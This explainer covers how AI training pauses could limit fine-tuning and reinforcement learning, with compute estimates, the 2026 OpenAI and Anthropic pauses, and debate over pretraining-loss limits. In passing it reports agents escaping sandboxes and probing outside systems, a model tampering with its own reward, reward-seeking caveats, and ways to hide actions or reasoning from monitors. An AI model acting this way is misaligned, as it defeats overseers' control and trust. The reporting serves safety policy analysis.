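# Limiting fine-tuning during a pause on AI training

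## What a pause on AI training stops, and what fine-tuning is

A pause on AI training is a rule or agreement that temporarily stops some or all training of more capable AI models. Under a total pause, companies may only run the models they already have. A partial pause can let them keep adjusting those models, which is called fine-tuning, but someone then has to decide how much to allow. The limit can apply to the compute used in each training run (the amount of arithmetic the chips perform), the number of runs in a period, or how fast and how heavily a company may use its chips for training. All of these limits depend on outsiders being able to check them. The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each halted parts of their own training and continued others.

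### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training changes the weights, while running the model to get outputs, known as inference, does not.

Pretraining comes first and has traditionally been the largest stage. The model starts from random weights and works through trillions of tokens of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. Performance is measured by the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026)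 describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and notes that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. The pretrained model has wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as in an exam paper.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write examples of requests and good responses, and the developer trains the model to predict each response token by token. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but there is far less data, and it is carefully chosen. This stage mostly changes how the model responds. It learns to answer questions, follow a format, refuse certain requests or use the vocabulary of a profession.

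In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, called rollouts, instead of learning from a written response. A grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the better ones more probable. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. In a common version of RL, each attempt then counts by its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the right attempts become more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. Because trainers only need to know how to check the answer, not how to solve the problem, RL can take a model beyond what they could have written out for it. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful,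 honest and harmless among the things RL teaches.

RL changes a model's behavior as well as its skill, and not always in the way the developer wanted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two examples. In February the company discarded three days of an RL run on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to a reviewer on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and to add excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to weights saved before the habit appeared. Later, as an experiment, it trained a model on 80 RL environments in which cheating earned reward (an environment is a task together with its tools and its grader). In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed computer system meant to contain it, and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did nothing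 as severe. Anthropic published no compute figure for either run, so a regulator could not use these cases to set a safe run size.

All of these methods can alter every weight in a model, but they can also be used with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning can change all d × k entries. LoRA instead adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, W holds about 67 million numbers and the adapter, made up of B and A, holds 262,144, or 0.4 per cent as many. This limits the possible changes, since BA can alter what the matrix does along at most 16 independent directions. A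 developer can store the adapter in a small separate file, swap it for another or add it permanently into W. LoRA works with both supervised fine-tuning and RL.

Some writers use "fine-tuning" only for the supervised stage. Here it means any further training of an existing model, including RL, unless a source defines it more narrowly. "Post-training" means all the training after pretraining that changes a model's weights. Fine-tuning and pretraining can be hard to separate, because a developer could train a finished model on another trillion tokens of ordinary web text. That would count as fine-tuning under this definition, but it would be effectively the same as pretraining. A rule based on the name of the method would encourage developers to do this, which is a good reason to count compute.

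### Counting the compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, but a limit in FLOP restricts how much computation a training run may use, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts how fast the run may proceed.

Analysts usually measure chip speed against the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert a fleet into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. A chip with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s counts as 2.5. The conversion is rough because it varies with the number format and ignores memory and network speed, which often determine how fast a chip really works. It is reasonable to assume that chips run at about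 40 per cent of their peak speed in large training runs.

A run's compute depends on the operations performed with each weight. Most of a model's weights are in matrices, and for every token the model multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W to get an output y = Wx. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Inference requires only the forward pass.

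Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each number in the model changed a little. At each layer it starts from a vector g, the sensitivity of the loss to every entry of y, and it has two jobs to do:

1. It carries the sensitivity back to the previous layer by multiplying g by the transpose of W. This again takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 2 FLOP.
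2. It finds the sensitivity of the loss to the weights themselves by multiplying each entry of g by each entry of x and adding the result to a running total for the batch. That is another 2 FLOP per weight.

Two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass make six, which gives the standard estimate

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For inference the figure is about 2 × N × D. "Active" matters because many large models send each token through only some of their weights, and the idle ones cost no arithmetic. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and can become considerable in long rollouts. It also leaves out the update of the weights, which happens once per batch. Developers who save memory by redoing the forward pass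 during training end up closer to 8 than to 6.

The figures in this paragraph are this reference's own. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 35 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 20,000 times less, and would take eight H100s a little over two days.

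The same calculation (again this reference's own) gives less obvious results for LoRA and RL. LoRA trains only 0.4 per cent of the numbers in the example above, but it saves only about a third of the compute. The forward pass still runs through all of W, and the backward pass still has to carry gradients back through it. LoRA skips only the step that computes gradients for the frozen weights themselves, which reduces the total from about 6 FLOP to about 4, so its main saving is in memory.

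In RL, the model generates rollouts at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer then trains on them at 6. If the developer trains on every rollout once, inference is a quarter of the computation. If the developer trains on only one rollout in four, the total is 2 + 6/4 = 3.5 FLOP per parameter per generated token, of which inference is 57 per cent. This inference is the same kind of computation as serving a customer, so a compute limit for RL has to specify whether generating rollouts counts towards it.

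### From inference only to a ceiling on all training

A pause can cut into this process at several points.

| Form of pause | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, including RL | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Ceiling on all training | Only small runs | Only small runs | Continues |
| Halt to pretraining alone | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Halt to selected RL runs | Continues | Continues in part | Continues |

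The strictest version comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Companies would have to spend all of their compute on inference for outside customers, and any chip without a customer would stand idle. The rule's advantage is simplicity, since an inspector needs to know only whether a chip is serving customers. The group notes that companies could still generate training data to use once the pause ends, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. It regards this kind of pause as a stopgap. In its looser follow-up, companies would have to spend only a set share of their compute on customers and published safety research, and could train with some of the rest.

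A ceiling on all training is based instead on the idea that small runs are tolerable and large ones are not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement of this type, which would restrict the scale of training and keep today's AI applications available. A halt to pretraining alone is much weaker, because it prevents new base models but lets developers apply as much RL as they like to the models they have. How much a developer gives up under such a halt depends on how much capability RL can add. A developer that has just finished a pretraining run gives up very little by promising not to start another for a few weeks.

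Some proposals would restrict more than training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause on all AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. This pause would cover experiments and the design of new algorithms as well as large training runs. The AI Futures Project also suggests that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A pause could also be triggered by a test result instead of starting on a fixed date. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer stop certain research and development whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would stop related work when they heard of the failure, and everyone would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

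Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the wide versions of a pause. He considers a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are large, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He wants to slow down, and to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the risk became that small.

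### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It had also suspended some inference, in research jobs where a frontier model could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. OpenAI did not list pretraining among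 the things it stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

The second halt came in late September. Five days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, an agent in an RL-style search task had slipped past a network filter and reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that, by OpenAI's timeline, an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes, human reviewers followed three minutes later, and the training task ended after two and a half hours. This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its latest models. In a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents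 Probed Government Sites*, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. The halt lasted less than a week. Training restarted on 1 October with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models.

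Anthropic's first pause was narrower in the company's own account than in the press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems. In its statement of 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused the higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models, built a classifier to detect escape attempts, and deployed it in those environments. By the end of August most RL was running again, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. A model can keep training on all its other tasks during such a pause.

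The November pause applied to pretraining, at the other end of the process. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. He said the purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, and denied that an incident had prompted the delay, in a paragraph reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

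Neither company defined its pause by a quantity of compute. OpenAI came closest when it held back its "largest" RL run and let "smaller-scale" training proceed, but it published no FLOP threshold separating the two. The companies mostly set limits on tools, internet access and particular environments, based on what they considered dangerous that month. That is sensible for a company securing its own systems, but it gives outsiders very little to measure.

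As of early December 2026, no outsider had publicly confirmed any of the four pauses. The closest to a confirmation was a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, but it covered security, not whether training had stopped. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes. Anthropic was also planning a METR review of its incidents.

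A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a batch of models and be spending the six weeks on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would surely blow the whistle on a fake pause. That may be right, but it makes the check depend on one employee being willing to speak out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked in Nolan's article for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic also says that coordinated pacing across the industry should be verifiable, and Amodei has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

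Such an evaluator would have had trouble with the pauses of 2026 as the companies worded them. To confirm OpenAI's August halt, the evaluator would have had to know which models the company intended to deploy. The evaluator could have confirmed Anthropic's delay by establishing that no large pretraining run was under way, but this would not have settled the commenter's suspicion, because the terms did not forbid post-training at full speed.

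## Why a pause might allow fine-tuning, and how much capability it can add

A pause can exempt fine-tuning with little downside if fine-tuning mostly makes small refinements to a finished model. But if it can turn a middling model into one of the best in the world, halting only pretraining would do little to stop AI capabilities from advancing. The evidence since 2023 is closer to the second possibility, though there are still good reasons to allow some fine-tuning.

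### What an exemption would be for

Developers keep finding faults in models after they release them. For example, a user discovers a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals, or an attacker hides commands in a web page and the model follows them. A developer can mitigate some of these faults without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt or filtering inputs and outputs. But a good filter is often a trained model itself. Anthropic's response to its incidents last summer included a new classifier to catch escape attempts, which a rule against all training would probably have forbidden. Under a pause that allowed only inference, a developer with a badly flawed model could do little except work around the flaw or withdraw the model.

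Fairly small amounts of fine-tuning can fix known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open-weight models (2 to 7 billion parameters), whose weights anyone can download. The failures included deception, making up facts, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip, and send it to a separate program for scoring. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The agents were not allowed to train the small model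 to copy a stronger one, so most methods trained it on a selection of its own outputs.

On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held when Chen and colleagues applied their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it.

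An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. By this reference's own estimate, half an hour at 40 per cent of that peak takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, some 800 times less than the billion-token fine-tuning run in the previous section. A total of 150 such attempts would take about 10^20 FLOP.

The approach also worked on a much bigger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Trained with Sonnet's best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated behavioral audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. By comparison, published recipes for open-weight models have used between 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons.

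All of this concerns faults that already have a test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the fixes survive heavy RL on other tasks, which a developer might well do next. They also expect that some faults will show up only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. The escapes of 2026 look more like these faults than like sycophancy. A small allowance would therefore cover routine repairs, but it might be too small to fix the problems that led to the pauses.

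Safety researchers sometimes have to train models that they would never release. For example, Anthropic trained a model in environments that rewarded cheating and learned how this affected the model. Evaluators may also fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if someone trained it to try.

Another reason to allow fine-tuning is that customers use it to adapt models to their own needs. A hospital may want a model that writes notes in its own format, and a bank may want one that knows the names of its products. Much of this needs only a small adapter, or no training at all, since a model can also look things up in documents during inference. But a total ban would affect many firms that aren't trying to build more capable models, and they would presumably lobby against it. An exemption partly answers Amodei's complaint about lost benefits. It also makes a pause easier to accept, though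 nobody knows by how much.

A regulator can't easily allow beneficial fine-tuning and forbid the rest. Chen's agents raised scores on safety tests, but someone could use the same loop of proposing, training and scoring to try to raise scores on a coding test. This would hardly matter if fine-tuning could add only a little capability.

### Equal loss, unequal models

People have known for some time that cheap training can add a lot of capability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have had the same effect as various improvements made after pretraining. Most of the improvements were equivalent to using more than five times as much pretraining compute, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Their examples, such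 as better prompting and teaching a model to use a web browser, predate large-scale RL, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

A newer and much more striking comparison came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set pretraining loss beside capability for a series of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column adds public scores for the same models from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

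| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically (as a geometric mean) gave the right next token a probability of about 40 per cent, because e^−0.904 ≈ 0.40. GPT-4.5's lower loss corresponds to about 42 per cent. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Anthropic used its own data and units, so its loss of 0.279 cannot be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 0.904. Only the trends within each company are comparable, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

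The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index or Anthropic's in-house version. The index puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts how well the model does on that benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. OpenAI achieved this gain, which is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, with hardly any change in pretraining loss.

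GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, not the most.

Models like o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from compute spent at inference, which every form of pause allows. But they learned to use that compute through RL. The scores are uncertain, especially for older models. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4o runs from 118 to 131, and its interval for o3 runs from 144 to 149. These don't overlap, so the gap between the two models is real, but the small step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet could be noise.

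This year's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. By 机器之心's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with nearly the same loss (0.248 against 0.250). An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored lower (175.8 against 177.4). Pretraining still matters, though. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's best internal model of November 2026, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.225 while the score rose from 140.5 to 186.3. The published figures don't show how much of that 46-point gain came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

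Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This conclusion depends on OpenAI's loss curve being right. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Epoch AI's data also suggest that post-training and reasoning models drove progress, since the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to reasoning models and RL.

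Pretraining progress then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's summary of the analysis, capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, so a given drop in loss does not reliably bring a given gain in capability. Still, a halt to pretraining would probably have set OpenAI back little in 2024, and it would set it back a good deal more now.

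### More compute, better methods and abilities already there

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could have come from more RL compute, better RL methods, or abilities that the pretrained model already had but rarely showed. The cause matters for a pause because a limit on compute would mainly affect the first of these.

The effect of compute is the easiest to write down. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the success rate R after C FLOP of RL as an S-shaped curve:

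R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an example with numbers chosen for this report, a model starts at a success rate of 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with B equal to 1. It succeeds 24 per cent of the time at a tenth of C_mid, 40 per cent at C_mid, 56 per cent at ten times C_mid, and just under 60 per cent at a hundred times C_mid. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add 16 points, and the third adds 3.

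Most real runs seem to stop well before the flat part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only at a late stage, far beyond the reach of most RL training on a limited budget. Up to that stage a simpler formula fits just as well:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Starting from the success rate at some reference level of compute, every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount, b. Going from 1 to 10 units of compute adds as much as going from 10 to 100, so a limit that cuts a developer's RL compute by 90 per cent lowers the success rate by only b. These curves do not forecast very far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found its predictions highly reliable up to double the compute for maths, and less so for coding and planning, so a regulator deciding whether to allow ten times more would be largely guessing.

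For frontier models there is only a rough figure. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training compute and reasoning at inference by another order of magnitude. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's index and 4.5 points higher on Epoch AI's. That suggests ten times the RL and ten times the reasoning together add about 5 points, though this is again this reference's own estimate and is based on a single pair of models. The earlier gain from GPT-4o to o1 was around 15 points, and presumably much of that came from the new method, since o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model.

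How much capability RL adds also depends on the starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on some of them using puzzles with a single correct solution. At a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL, so their b was larger. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths text behaved the same way.

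Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split between pretraining and RL at each total budget. For the smallest model they tested this on (20 million parameters), the best share for RL rose from 5 per cent at low budgets to 32 per cent at high ones. RL on a weak pretrained model was mostly wasted. These models are tiny, and the percentages may not carry over to frontier models, but the trend is evidence against the hope that a well-pretrained model has little left to gain from RL.

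*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), an empirical study of RL on maths problems, covers two other ways in which returns might flatten. Larger models learned more from each unit of compute, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. Moderate reuse of the same problems worked well, so running out of fresh ones was less of an obstacle than it might seem. Performance depended on the total amount of training data, including repeats.

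Better methods are harder to limit. In the simple formula above, a method that is m times more efficient has the same effect as m times more compute:

R = R_ref + b × log₁₀(m × C / C_ref)

If a rule fixes compute (C), a developer can still improve the method (m), and a tenfold improvement in method cancels a tenfold cut in compute. A new method can also raise the ceiling A, which adding compute to the old method cannot do. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress is now the main source of growth in capability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than outsiders tended to assume. Chen's agents are a small example of what this could mean during a pause. They got better results by finding better methods, and each attempt took at most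 half an hour on one chip.

On latent abilities, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) states the common view that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 per cent. If RL raises the first-attempt rate to 80 per cent but leaves pass@16 unchanged, RL has made the model far more reliable at something it could already do.

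Shen and colleagues saw much of this in chess. RL consistently raised the first-attempt success rate, but for the larger models pass@16 hardly moved and sometimes fell. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also strengthened correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5 per cent, along with some wrong moves. Whether a correct move with a 2 per cent probability counts as something the model could already find is partly a matter of judgement.

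Limits on training don't contain latent ability very well during a pause, because anyone who can check the answers can sample the original model many times and keep the correct ones, which only requires inference. RL makes the model produce the correct answer on the first attempt. This helps most on long tasks, where an early mistake ruins everything after it, and on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer.

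### The dispute over a limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that would not restrict any of this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so developers should compare models by their perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. In a passage that Davidmanheim reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

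A limit on loss is attractive because a single number covers a wide range of abilities and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Loss can also give early warning, because a developer knows it before RL begins. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. The company's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four (this reference's own calculation), so a first limit would have to come very soon to do any good.

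Losses can be compared across companies, but this takes some adjustment because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead, and testing every model on the same text, corrects for this. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no specific proposal and that such adjustments were easy.

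Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool and an early warning but opposes using it as a limit, partly because the table above shows how much such a limit would miss. He also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, perhaps by changing how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by training for a somewhat different objective. Customers do not pay for low loss, so nobody would complain. A company could look worse on a capability index only by weakening its product or lying.

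Kaplan's most serious objection is that capping pretraining would push companies to apply very intense RL to smaller, cheaper base models, or even to slip ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. He believes this would be more dangerous, because Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and intense optimisation against even one with a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he compares four models that entered post-training at about the same time. Misaligned behavior on an automated audit fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

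This is weak evidence for such an important claim. Kaplan calls it preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison varies only the size of the base model, but his argument also needs the intensity of the RL to vary. A proper test would audit a small model with heavy RL and a large model with light RL, both trained to the same capability. Anthropic probably has the models to do this, and publishing the results would be very useful.

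Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks this way as loss falls, and it reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan concedes the point and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He argues that the monitoring models will also improve with pretraining. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers.

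Shen and colleagues' chess results suggest that the two chief scientists are both right, but about different conditions. With RL compute held fixed, pretraining loss predicted the final model's performance very well, as Pachocki would expect. Kaplan's comparisons come from a period when OpenAI was enormously increasing its RL effort, and in those comparisons loss predicted very little. So a limit on loss would work best alongside some limit on RL, and worst in a pause that exempts fine-tuning completely.

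In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a stronger claim than Kaplan about how much capability fine-tuning could add. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". They think that system could then most likely build smarter ones despite the limit on pre-training. They give no calculation for this, and it is hard to see what calculation would settle it. But the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 makes the claim difficult to dismiss, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models are much better now than GPT-4o's was.

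They also worry that companies could game the perplexity measure. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this immediately, but there are subtler tricks, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a company is cheating or has adopted a new training objective. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps fine-tune the model to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. So even enforcing a limit on pretraining may require some fine-tuning.

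Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, if a reasonable third party runs it. They see its failure to cover post-training as a reason to add more rules later, not to reject this one. A limit with gaps would still slow AI development, blatant gaming would probably be detected, and the companies would have a working standard that they could tighten. They acknowledge that a partial rule could crowd out a better one, but think this is unlikely to outweigh the benefit.

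Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that limiting which models companies may create is a fundamentally bad way to slow down. He would prefer to cap the compute used for AI research or make companies wait before they use new models. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

Stein-Perlman's main objection applies to nearly every pause that stops large training runs but not research. Companies keep discovering better training methods but can't use them in large pretraining runs, so the discoveries accumulate, and companies apply them all at once when the pause ends. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic raised the same concern about a limit on pretraining.

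Suppose, for illustration, that researchers make pretraining three times more efficient each year. After a two-year pause, the first new run would achieve as much on the same chips as a run with nine times the compute would have before the pause. If the company had also quadrupled its number of chips in that time, the combined increase in effective compute would be 36-fold. Without a pause, the same improvement would have arrived in several smaller steps, and people would have had some time to study each model before the next.

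The discoveries may also leak or be stolen during the pause, and a country or company outside the agreement would then benefit from research that its owners aren't using. Stein-Perlman expects that a theft by China would probably end the whole slowdown abruptly.

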